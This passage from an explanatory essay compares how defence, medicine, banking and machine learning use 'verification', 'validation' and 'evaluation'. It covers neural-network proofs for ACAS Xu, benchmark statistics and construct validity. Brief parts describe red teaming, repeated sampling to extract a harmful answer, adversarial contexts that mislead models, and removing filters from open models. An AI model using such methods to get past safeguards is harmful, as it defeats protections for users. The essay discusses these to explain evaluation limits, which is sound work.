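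### Defence and public policy: deciding whether to buy or continue

Armed forces buy much of their equipment from contractors, who want it to pass its tests. The main term in this field is "test and evaluation". Testing produces data, and evaluation means working out what the data mean for a decision, such as whether to redesign a system or buy it. Developmental testing helps engineers while they develop a system, and operational testing shows whether troops can use it for its mission under realistic conditions.

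AI makes it harder to base an evaluation on test results. If a truck's brakes work at ten different speeds, an engineer can reasonably assume that they work at the speeds in between. But a small change to an image may completely change a learned model's output. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) attributes the difficulty of generalising from particular tests to this sensitivity, unpredictable outputs and frequent changes to the systems. Its remedies include involving testers early and making sure that requirements can be tested in practice.

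The final judgement also depends on more than accuracy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to determine whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where it applies, lethal. They must test the model with the rest of the system and with the people who operate it.

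Neither document consistently follows Boehm's distinction. The guidebook recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof, for more precise "validation", where a software engineer would expect "verification". The manual uses "verification" for running operational test cases to see how a model behaves in its operational context, which many engineers would call validation.

In public policy, "evaluation" is the broad term for judging whether a programme is worth having. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has six criteria that aid agencies widely use: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Impact is therefore one part of an evaluation. A job-training scheme might be effective, since it meets its target for certificates, but have little impact because most trainees would have found work anyway.

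Programme evaluators need a broad sense of "evaluation" because they must judge much more than whether a programme meets its specification. A ministry that has paid for a programme wants to know whether to continue it, and the answer depends on costs, alternatives and side effects that the designers may never have written down. Scriven, who comes from this tradition, would judge a product by its users' needs rather than its maker's intentions.

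### Digital medicine: validation in two steps

Digital medicine inherited vocabulary from engineers and doctors. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile the two vocabularies for products that use sensors and algorithms to measure the body or behaviour, such as a wristband that measures how fast someone walks. They compared six guidance documents from different disciplines and called the comparisons "confusing at best". Some documents defined both verification and validation, two did not define verification, and some split validation in two.

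Their solution has three steps, usually with different people responsible for each.

1. Verification takes place at the bench, before anyone wears the product. Engineers might put the wristband's motion sensor on a shaking platform whose acceleration they know, and check that the readings match within limits fixed beforehand.
2. Analytical validation tests the algorithm that turns those readings into a walking speed. Volunteers wear the wristband while the researchers measure their speed by a trusted method.
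3. Clinical validation asks whether the speed reveals anything about health in a particular group of patients, for example whether it predicts dementia in older adults.

Goldsack and colleagues split validation into analytical and clinical validation because the engineering definition didn't cover whether a measurement is clinically useful. For hardware and software, they wrote, validation traditionally confirms that a product accurately measures what it claims to measure. A wristband could measure walking speed perfectly and still be of no use to a doctor if walking speed had nothing to do with the disease in question. The V3 framework borrows the split from researchers who develop biological markers, such as substances in the blood.

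A manufacturer can also use the steps to decide what to repeat after a change. New software for calculating the speed requires a new analytical validation, but if the sensor is the same, the bench tests do not need repeating. A new group of patients may require both kinds of validation again. Goldsack and colleagues give the example of a step counter developed with healthy college athletes, which is unlikely to count accurately for someone with nerve damage or an abnormal gait.

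Passing all three steps does not show that anyone's health improves. That depends on "clinical utility", which Goldsack and colleagues consider necessary but leave outside the framework. They say people typically assess it through usability and user-experience testing. This is a weak point, because such tests can show that patients are able and willing to wear a wristband, but can hardly show that wearing it made them healthier.

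### Validation sets and valid tests

In machine learning, a "validation set" is a portion of the data that developers use to make choices about a model. They train several versions with different settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each example, and keep the version that scores best on the validation set. That score is likely to be a little too high, because they chose the version for doing well on those examples, so they need a separate test set to estimate how well it does on new data.

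Checking a model against a validation set does not validate it in the engineer's sense. The Department of Defense says in its manual that validation data come from the same population as the training data, so they can show little about a new setting. The department distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one, tune it with the validation set, and share a test set with the government's testers. The testers also keep an independent test set that developers never see, which includes unfamiliar kinds of examples and may contain faulty inputs.

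Another term from the same vocabulary is "cross-validation", which CHAI describes as splitting the data into several subsets and training and testing the model repeatedly. This makes the estimate of performance steadier, but every subset comes from the same collection. A hospital manager who read that a model had been "cross-validated on 40,000 patients" might well think that 40,000 patients had tried it.

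Psychologists use "valid" in yet another way. An engineer validates a product, whereas a psychologist wants to know whether a test supports the conclusions people draw from its scores, such as whether a high mark on an intelligence test reflects intelligence or only practice at puzzles. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter for the OECD on instruments for evaluating AI, take their categories from the American standards for educational and psychological testing. Under validity they include whether an instrument covers a representative range of what it is meant to measure, and whether other skills contaminate the result, as when a reading test with tiny print partly measures eyesight.

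The two senses are independent. A valid medical exam might show that the clinic's chatbot isn't valid because it knows too little medicine. A chatbot that suits the clinic well might also score poorly on a badly designed exam. NIST's outline lists "validation" and "validity (of a TEVV approach)" as separate terms that the standard would define.

These meanings overlap when the product is itself a measuring instrument, like the wristband. To find out whether it suits its purpose, evaluators mostly have to find out whether its measurements mean what people take them to mean. It makes sense, then, that Goldsack and colleagues name psychometricians, specialists in psychological measurement, among the people who already know how to do clinical validation.

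### What counts as a red team?

"Red teaming" has changed in meaning more than most of these terms as it moved into AI. In military exercises, a red team plays the enemy or argues against a plan by showing how an enemy might exploit it. Cybersecurity firms adopted the term for simulating a real attack on a whole organisation, often without warning most of its defenders. The client learns whether the attackers got in, whether its staff noticed, and how they responded.

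AI developers use "red teaming" to describe a biologist probing a model for dangerous knowledge, paid volunteers trying to make a chatbot say something offensive, and software that generates thousands of hostile prompts. Often there is no defender and no particular enemy. NIST wants its standard to avoid such clashes in meaning, but it has not said which use should be standard.

The difference affects what a red-team report can show. Most AI developers would call what the clinic's nurse and security tester did "red teaming". A traditional security team would also have wanted to know whether anyone at the clinic noticed a week of strange conversations. If the clinic later told its insurer that it had "completed a red-team exercise", the insurer could easily conclude that someone had tested the staff.

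It would help if descriptions of red teaming named the target and the imagined opponent, as in "two people tried for a week to make the chatbot give unsafe advice". Insisting on the military meaning seems futile by now, and the AI meaning describes useful work. CISA's requirement that the team come from outside concerns how far to trust the result, not what the team did.

### One test, six names

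Suppose the clinic's vendor also sells a model that reads patients' records and predicts who will need a hospital bed in the next thirty days. The vendor sets aside 5,000 records, trains the model on the rest, and finds that its predictions are correct for 91% of the 5,000. Each profession has its own name for this measurement and would want different things before approving the model.

| Profession | What it would call the measurement | What more it would want before approval |
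|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A test, and part of verification if a requirement sets a minimum accuracy | Checks of the other requirements, and evidence that the product meets the clinic's needs |
| Banking | Holdout or out-of-sample testing, as part of development | A critical review of the design and data, a comparison with later outcomes, and a plan for monitoring |
| Defence | A developmental test of the model | Records withheld from the vendor, then trials of the whole system with its real operators |
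| Digital medicine | Analytical validation, or part of clinical validation if the records come from the intended patients | Proof that the input data are sound, results for the intended patients and setting, and evidence of clinical utility |
| Programme evaluation | Performance data | Evidence that using the model improved care compared with not using it, at an acceptable cost |
| Machine learning | Evaluation on a test set | Usually a comparison with other models, since a researcher has no approval to give |

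The entry for digital medicine is an analogy, because the V3 framework was designed for products with sensors and this model reads records. It also matters whether the vendor is honest about how it used the 5,000 records. If it used them to choose between versions of the model, a machine-learning researcher would call them a validation set and discount the score.

Most of the names in the middle column are only a matter of vocabulary. In AI, "test data" often just means data that a model was not trained on, and NIST sensibly treats the overlap with "testing" as harmless as long as people can tell the two uses apart. The ranking of the broad words is also only a matter of vocabulary. A bank's validators and a government's evaluators could do identical work, and renaming it would not require anyone to collect more records.

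The right-hand column is different because it lists demands that translating the terms would not satisfy. A banker who rejects a holdout sample understands what the researcher means by it but disagrees about how much past data can show about the future. The defence tester doesn't trust a score on data the vendor has seen, and the programme evaluator would point out that even a perfect prediction helps nobody if the clinic has no nurse free to act on it.

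These standards reflect how much harm mistakes do in each profession and how late they are discovered. A researcher who publishes an inflated score can correct it next year, but a bank that relies on a faulty model may be stuck with thousands of bad loans. This doesn't mean every AI product should meet the strictest standard in the table. The Federal Reserve ties the rigour of oversight to a model's purpose and to how much depends on its output. A clinic could do the same, applying far less scrutiny to a model that schedules reminder calls than to one that helps decide who gets a bed.

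These professions would give the clinic less help with its chatbot. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies left generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, published by the consultancy CRA in July 2026, still described the agencies' request for information on such models as planned. The Department of Defense also excludes generative AI from its manual until test procedures mature.

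## Can a large learned model be verified or validated?

Bank supervisors and the Department of Defense had some reason to leave generative AI out of their guidance, since a large language model often has no written requirements to verify it against and no known use to validate it for. Much smaller networks are easier to verify, and engineers have verified some of them by mathematical proof, the strictest form of verification. The best-known case is a set of networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

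### Proving a property of a small network

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This is large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 internal nodes and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, which are to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

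Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient in *Reluplex*, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, checks every point in a region at once.

One property they checked concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network should not then advise carrying on. To make this precise enough to prove, they wrote it as a set of conditions on the inputs:

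- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Whenever all of these hold, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score.

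Reluplex tries to prove the property by searching for an exception, an input that meets all the conditions and still gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineers have an example to study. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region, including at the infinitely many points nobody tested.

The search is hard because each node can be "on" or "off". A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer. If the total is positive, the node is on and outputs that total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If an engineer knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex solves efficiently. But 300 nodes can be on or off in 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

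Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of on and off nodes. It starts with a rough guess at all the values in the network and temporarily lets some nodes break the rule that links their outputs to their totals. It repairs these nodes one at a time. If it has to repair the same node five times, it splits the search into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off. It also narrows the range of values that each node can take. If a node's total has to be positive, the node is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others.

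The smallest example in the Reluplex paper is a network with two hidden nodes, an input between 0 and 1, and an output that always equals the input. To find an input that gives an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. One hidden node must now pass on 0.5, so its total and the network's input must both rise to 0.5. The other node's total falls to −0.5, for which 0 is the correct output. All the values are now consistent, so the search ends with an input of 0.5 and no splits.

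Katz and colleagues checked the head-on property on 42 of the 45 networks in just under eight hours of total computing time and found no exceptions. Other properties gave mixed results. The search ran out of time on some, and on one network it found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

The most instructive failure involved a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. In 35 networks it could. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The search had exposed a poor requirement, but recognising this took people who understood the system.

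### What the proof leaves open

A proof can cover less than its description suggests. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out rounding errors in its answers. The head-on property is also narrow, because at those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would come too late to make much difference.

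The larger gap is that each property concerns a single piece of advice, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined complete encounters, in which the networks give new advice every second and the aircraft moves in response. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. They started from every way the two aircraft could end up within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the encounter could have begun at a safe distance. In some cases it could, and they confirmed that the original networks led to collisions. These networks were early prototypes, but the result shows that a network can satisfy a proved property and still fail at its main task.

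### How far the tools reach

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition, using standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), entrants had to choose their tools' settings before the final tests became public.

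*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. Some originally took days. Bak and a colleague built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it came second overall.

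The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did less well on some other kinds of network. "Settled" means the tool either proved the property or found an exception.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
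| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The result in the last row is impressive, but it covers only whether small changes to a particular image, sometimes to a single pixel, could change its label. A proof that they can't doesn't show that the network recognises dogs. The transformers are more relevant to language models, most of which use the same kind of architecture. These transformers were so hard to verify that the task's designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

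Eight of the 13 competing tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than the winner. ACT may be better at transformers, but the task's designers warn that the task may fail to reveal faulty proofs because they removed most of the questions with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

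### Why a language model is different

Size is the more familiar obstacle. Verifying properties of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the worst cases become infeasible as networks grow. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools for large networks therefore usually give up completeness. They enclose all the possible outputs of each layer in a simple, slightly oversized shape and pass that shape to the next layer. If the final shape contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. If it does contain one, the cause may be a real fault or just the extra room added at each layer, and the tool can't distinguish the two.

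Researchers have applied such methods to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The method certified 47.9% of queries about the attention mechanism in the model's second layer, compared with 0.2% for a rival method. Attention controls how the model combines information from different words. The guarantee covered only tiny changes to the input.

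Language models also choose their words partly at random, one after another, so the same prompt can get many different replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower limits on the probability of an acceptable reply to a given prompt, for much larger models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its program explores the possible replies, starting with the most likely, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each complete reply. If the accepted replies have a total probability of 90%, the rejected ones 4%, and the unexplored ones 6%, the chance of an acceptable reply must lie between 90% and 96%. The range narrows as the search goes on, and it is valid whenever the search stops.

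This is a real proof about a large language model, but it concerns a single prompt and depends on the checker. The checker might be a search for certain words or another language model acting as a judge. Wadhwa and colleagues admit that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantee is always relative to the checker the evaluator chose.

The lack of a specification would remain a problem even if computers were fast enough to check a model of any size. For ACAS Xu, a few inequalities could express "straight ahead and flying towards us". The clinic might want to prove that its chatbot never tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. The output is easy to specify because the chatbot has only four possible answers, but the input is hard to specify. "My chest is tight and my arm feels odd" could come from someone having a heart attack or from someone who strained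 a muscle moving a sofa. No formula picks out the messages that need an ambulance, which is largely why the clinic needs the chatbot.

It is just as hard to specify what a general assistant should output, because the same explanation of how a poison works may help a worried parent or a murderer. NIST acknowledges in its outline that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable" and that evaluators cannot make some requirements precise enough to verify.

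### What 3,000 clean tests show

The usual fallback is to test many times and calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If all n tests succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

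The clinic's engineer checked 3,000 replies and found the emergency number in every one. The failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so with 200 messages a day, the number might be missing once every five days. A general chatbot with the same test result and ten million uses a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day. Its developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower that upper bound to one failure a day. A single failure among the clinic's 3,000 replies would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to roughly one in 630.

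These figures hold only if each test is a fresh, random draw from real use, and tests seldom are. The engineer might have produced the 3,000 messages by rewording 30 basic ones. If the chatbot treats all versions of a message alike, there were effectively only 30 tests, and the bound is one in ten. Or the engineer might have written all the messages in English. If a tenth of the clinic's patients write in Portuguese, the chatbot could fail every one of them and still pass every test. NIST lists the need for samples that allow evaluators to generalise among the new problems they face when they have to rely on probabilities.

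The calculation also assumes the system stays the same. When the vendor switches to a newer model, the 3,000 results apply to a product the clinic no longer uses. The engineer can run the same messages through the new model, provided the vendor hasn't used them to improve it.

Test results don't predict how often a model will fail when people attack it deliberately. A message that makes the chatbot give dangerous advice might turn up by chance once in ten million messages, but anyone who discovers it can send it every day and post it online. Sometimes an attacker only needs to repeat a request. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 1,000 tries, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

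Wadhwa and colleagues tested models on a sample of adversarial contexts, in which someone surrounds a request with instructions designed to mislead the model. They counted a context as risky if the probability of an unacceptable reply exceeded a chosen limit. For every model and task they tried, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in the distribution they sampled were risky. Like any red-team result, that figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary users, and a low failure rate among ordinary users wouldn't have predicted it.

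So a statistical bound needs a description of the uses it covers. Someone can check a claim of "at most one failure in 1,000 messages like those our patients sent in March", but not a claim of "99.9% safe", because it doesn't specify any uses.

### Validating each application

The obstacle to validating a large learned model is that it has no intended use. One reply is that people need to validate only the products they build with the model. The clinic can validate its chatbot, and a law firm can validate its contract checker. This fits the ISO-based definition in NIST's table and is clearly the right approach for the clinic.

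It is also expensive, because thousands of organisations may have to do similar work, and a new version of the underlying model could make all of them start again. Digital medicine has a sensible rule for such changes, which is to repeat the steps they affect. But a customer can follow it only if the vendor announces the change and explains what it affected. That explanation is hard to give when even the developer can't predict how retraining will alter the model's behaviour.

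A bigger weakness is that much of the use of a general chatbot doesn't belong to any specific application. For example, someone may type their symptoms into a general chatbot instead of a triage product that a clinic has validated. The developer could define the intended use as answering whatever people ask, but no practical set of tests could cover that.

Developers could at least validate their models for the uses they know to be common. If many people ask a chatbot about symptoms, medical advice is one of its uses, even if the terms of service exclude it. This approach would still miss rare uses, but it seems better than treating a use as nobody's responsibility because no customer has built a product for it.

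### A behaviour document as the requirement

Evaluators could also take the missing requirements from the developer. Some AI companies publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and an evaluator could treat one as the specification. Outsiders could then check the model's behavior against a written standard, and the company would find it harder to excuse a failure by redefining success afterwards.

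How well this works depends on the rule. An evaluator can test "reply in the user's language" with a simple program and calculate a 3/n bound. A rule such as "be helpful without encouraging dependence" needs a judge, and two careful judges may disagree about the same reply. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge because it is cheap, but this measures agreement with that model's interpretation of the rule. Rules can also conflict. A chatbot that respects a patient's wish to stay at home may break a rule about preventing harm, and the document may leave the model to choose between them.

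The ACAS Xu researchers had a related problem on a small scale, when 35 networks broke a requirement and the researchers accepted the behaviour on good technical grounds. A company whose model breaks a published rule may have equally good grounds for changing the rule, or it may just want to release the model. Evaluators should therefore record which version of the document they used, and report failures against that version even if the company later rewrites it.

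Even perfect compliance would amount only to verification, since the developer probably wasn't thinking of a clinic forty minutes from the nearest emergency department.

### Proofs about the parts around the model

Ordinary software surrounds every language model that people use, and engineers know how to verify ordinary software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests using formal proof for code that AI systems write, for the software that connects a model to its tools, and for measures that contain it. If a model can send email only through a small program that accepts three addresses, engineers may be able to prove that the model cannot email any other address, whatever it does. The proof assumes, for example, that the model has no other connection to the internet, and someone has to check such assumptions separately.

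An engineer at the clinic could similarly add a rule that any message containing "chest pain" gets the answer "call an ambulance", and prove that the model can't override it. This would protect many patients. However, the rule would miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest, and it would tell one who writes "no chest pain" to call an ambulance, even though the proof is correct.

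A network might recognise more ways of describing the same problem and still be small enough to verify. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are an attempt at this. Their designers took questions to medical chatbots and questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated many rewordings of each. A language model turned every sentence into a list of numbers, and the designers drew a box around each group of rewordings. The verification tools then checked whether a small network would put every point in each box in the same class.

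The tools produced a proof for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found an exception in each of the other 662. These exceptions may matter less in practice than the count suggests, because an exception is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. The proofs are also limited, because a patient's wording may fall outside the box and the proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that turned the sentence into numbers.

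Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove its filters. For such models, proofs about the surrounding software protect only the users who keep it. These proofs are more useful for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, and the developer can include them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

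### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious answer is to build AI systems differently, so that each comes with a quantitative guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, with certainty or with a limit on the probability of failure.

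This would fill the gap in the ACAS Xu proofs, which covered the networks' advice but not the aircraft's movements. Bak and Tran's study had all three components: a world model made of equations for two aircraft, a specification that they stay at least 500 feet apart, and a verifier that worked backwards from collisions. They could guarantee safety only for an approximate version of the system, and only with tighter limits on the aircraft's speed. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that anyone could get a stronger guarantee for a system that talks to millions of people.

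The proposal partly addresses this. Its world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification, and it should make cautious assumptions where it is uncertain, if feasible. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how quickly pilots react can assume that they react slowly. But cautious assumptions about people can make the guarantee impossible. If the clinic's world model allows for patients who ignore all advice, no chatbot can guarantee that patients get care in time. A guarantee that assumes patients always follow advice wouldn't apply to real patients, because some of them don't.

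Faster proof tools would not solve this, because the hard part is describing people accurately and deciding what should count as harm. A guarantee based on a poor world model could even be worse than none if it leads the clinic to stop watching what patients do. The Singapore Consensus favours more research on quantitative guarantees, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

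The approach looks more promising where the world model is mostly physics. One task in VNN-COMP uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The tools check whether the predictions stay within an acceptable distance of the limits on power lines, generators and voltages when demand shifts slightly. Electrical engineers had defined those limits long before anyone trained networks to respect them. The winner settled 68 of the 69 questions.

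## What does a benchmark score establish?

Electrical engineers can state the safe limits of a power line in numbers, but nobody has written comparable limits for a good summary or sound medical advice. Developers of general-purpose models mostly publish benchmark scores instead. A benchmark score shows how well a model answered particular questions under particular conditions. People usually want to conclude more from it, such as how the model would do on other questions or how good it is at medicine, but each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

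### From answers to a number

GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks it down into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the problems) and a metric (whether each answer exactly matches the key). Turning these into a percentage involves a series of choices, and different choices can give the same model a different score.

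Benchmark developers first choose the questions. They may write new ones, collect them from exams, reuse an older benchmark or generate them with a language model. In every case, the questions are a sample from a much larger set that the developers could have asked.

The evaluator then chooses the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and how long it may reason before answering. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator because arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark, because a team that leaves it out may get a lower score from the same model. Evaluators may also not know exactly which version of a model they are testing. Several companies can host the same model, some of them in a compressed form, and the versions can differ materially in capability, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide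 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. Exact matching is consistent and takes few resources, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it for at least some questions. It can also be too strict, and may reject "twelve" when the listed answer is "12". Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers against a written marking scheme.

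Because models choose their words partly at random, evaluators may also ask each question several times and combine the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and gets five attempts. If evaluators average the attempts, its expected score is 50%. If one correct answer is enough, it passes 97% of the time, and if all five must be correct, it passes only 3% of the time. A programmer who can check five drafts and keep the best might care about the 97%, while a patient who asks a clinic's chatbot once cares about the 50%.

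### How precise is 80%?

Suppose the clinic's vendor also sells a cheaper model, which answers 160 of the same 200 exam questions correctly, or 80%. The standard error of this score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. This is the typical gap between a model's score on 200 questions and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 74% to 86%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

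The vendor's main model scored 87%, with an interval of about 82% to 91%. This overlaps the cheaper model's interval, but both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them one question at a time. Suppose the main model was right on 22 questions that the cheaper one missed, and the cheaper one was right on 8 that the main one missed. The main model leads by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 12 points. The main model is therefore probably better at questions like these. If the evaluator had kept only the two totals, they would have had to treat the models as if they had answered separate exams, and the difference would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

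Public leaderboards often imply much more precision than this. On 6 October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.90% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 67.04%. If these were simple shares of correct answers on separate sets of questions, each model would have to answer about 4,800 questions for a gap of that size to meet the 95% standard. The actual number would differ because the figures come from an index and the models can share questions. Reducing the standard error of a simple share to the second decimal place would take millions of questions.

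### These questions, or questions like these?

The standard error of 2.8 points treats the 200 questions as a sample from a larger set of similar questions. Sometimes people care only about those 200, such as when a developer wants to know whether an update made the model worse at a fixed list of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

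Running the same questions again gives a better estimate of benchmark accuracy because it averages out the model's inconsistency, but it can't remove the luck in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Suppose the cheaper model always gets 120 of the 200 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 80. Its true benchmark accuracy is 80%, and the standard errors are as follows.

| Runs of each question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
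|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.7 points |

Enough runs can reduce the first error to almost nothing, but the second can't fall below 1.7 points without new questions. If a model always got the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong, its second error would stay at 2.8 points however many times the evaluator ran the test.

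The usual formula is therefore valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger set, so a report of "a significant difference" is incomplete unless it specifies which accuracy was compared.

NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is a kind of regression that other fields have used for a long time. A simple version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them:

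log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and about a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2.4. The regression finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers, assuming that the difficulties follow a regular pattern such as a bell curve. The estimates of generalized accuracy are more precise than a simple average of the same data if that assumption is sound, but the intervals may be too narrow if it is wrong. Evaluators have some ways to check it.

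NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that their writers had labelled by difficulty. The labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for humans and models, or the labels may be wrong even for humans.

The regression can also separate two sources of error that an average combines. On the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about data tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The table questions varied widely in difficulty, but the models answered each one fairly consistently. The argument questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions for the tables and repeated runs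 for the arguments.

None of this widens the range of questions that a score covers. "Similar questions" means questions that the benchmark's developers might have produced in the same way. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy is related to reasoning, but a model could also get the answers by recalling similar problems.

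*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark that measures how models behave in simulated conversations, not how they affect people. To study how AI affects people's wellbeing, its developers had language models play teenagers and adults in six-turn conversations with ten leading models. Another language model judged whether each tested model behaved in ways that experts consider helpful or harmful. Across 48,540 conversations, *ImpactBench* reports that the tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Experts who reviewed some of the conversations mostly agreed with the judge.

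No human took part in any of these conversations, so the benchmark couldn't measure AI's impact on people. The experts' agreement is evidence that the behaviour occurred, but not of how it would affect a real teenager over a year. The benchmark may still be a good measure of whether models follow experts' advice about how to treat people.

Validity depends on the claim drawn from a score as well as on the benchmark. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful when people use the score as evidence of logical reasoning. They make a similar point about AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

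Psychologists have long checked a test's validity by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree with tests of the same property (convergent validity) but not too closely with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). Some safety benchmarks seem to fail the second check. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

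### A review of 445 benchmarks
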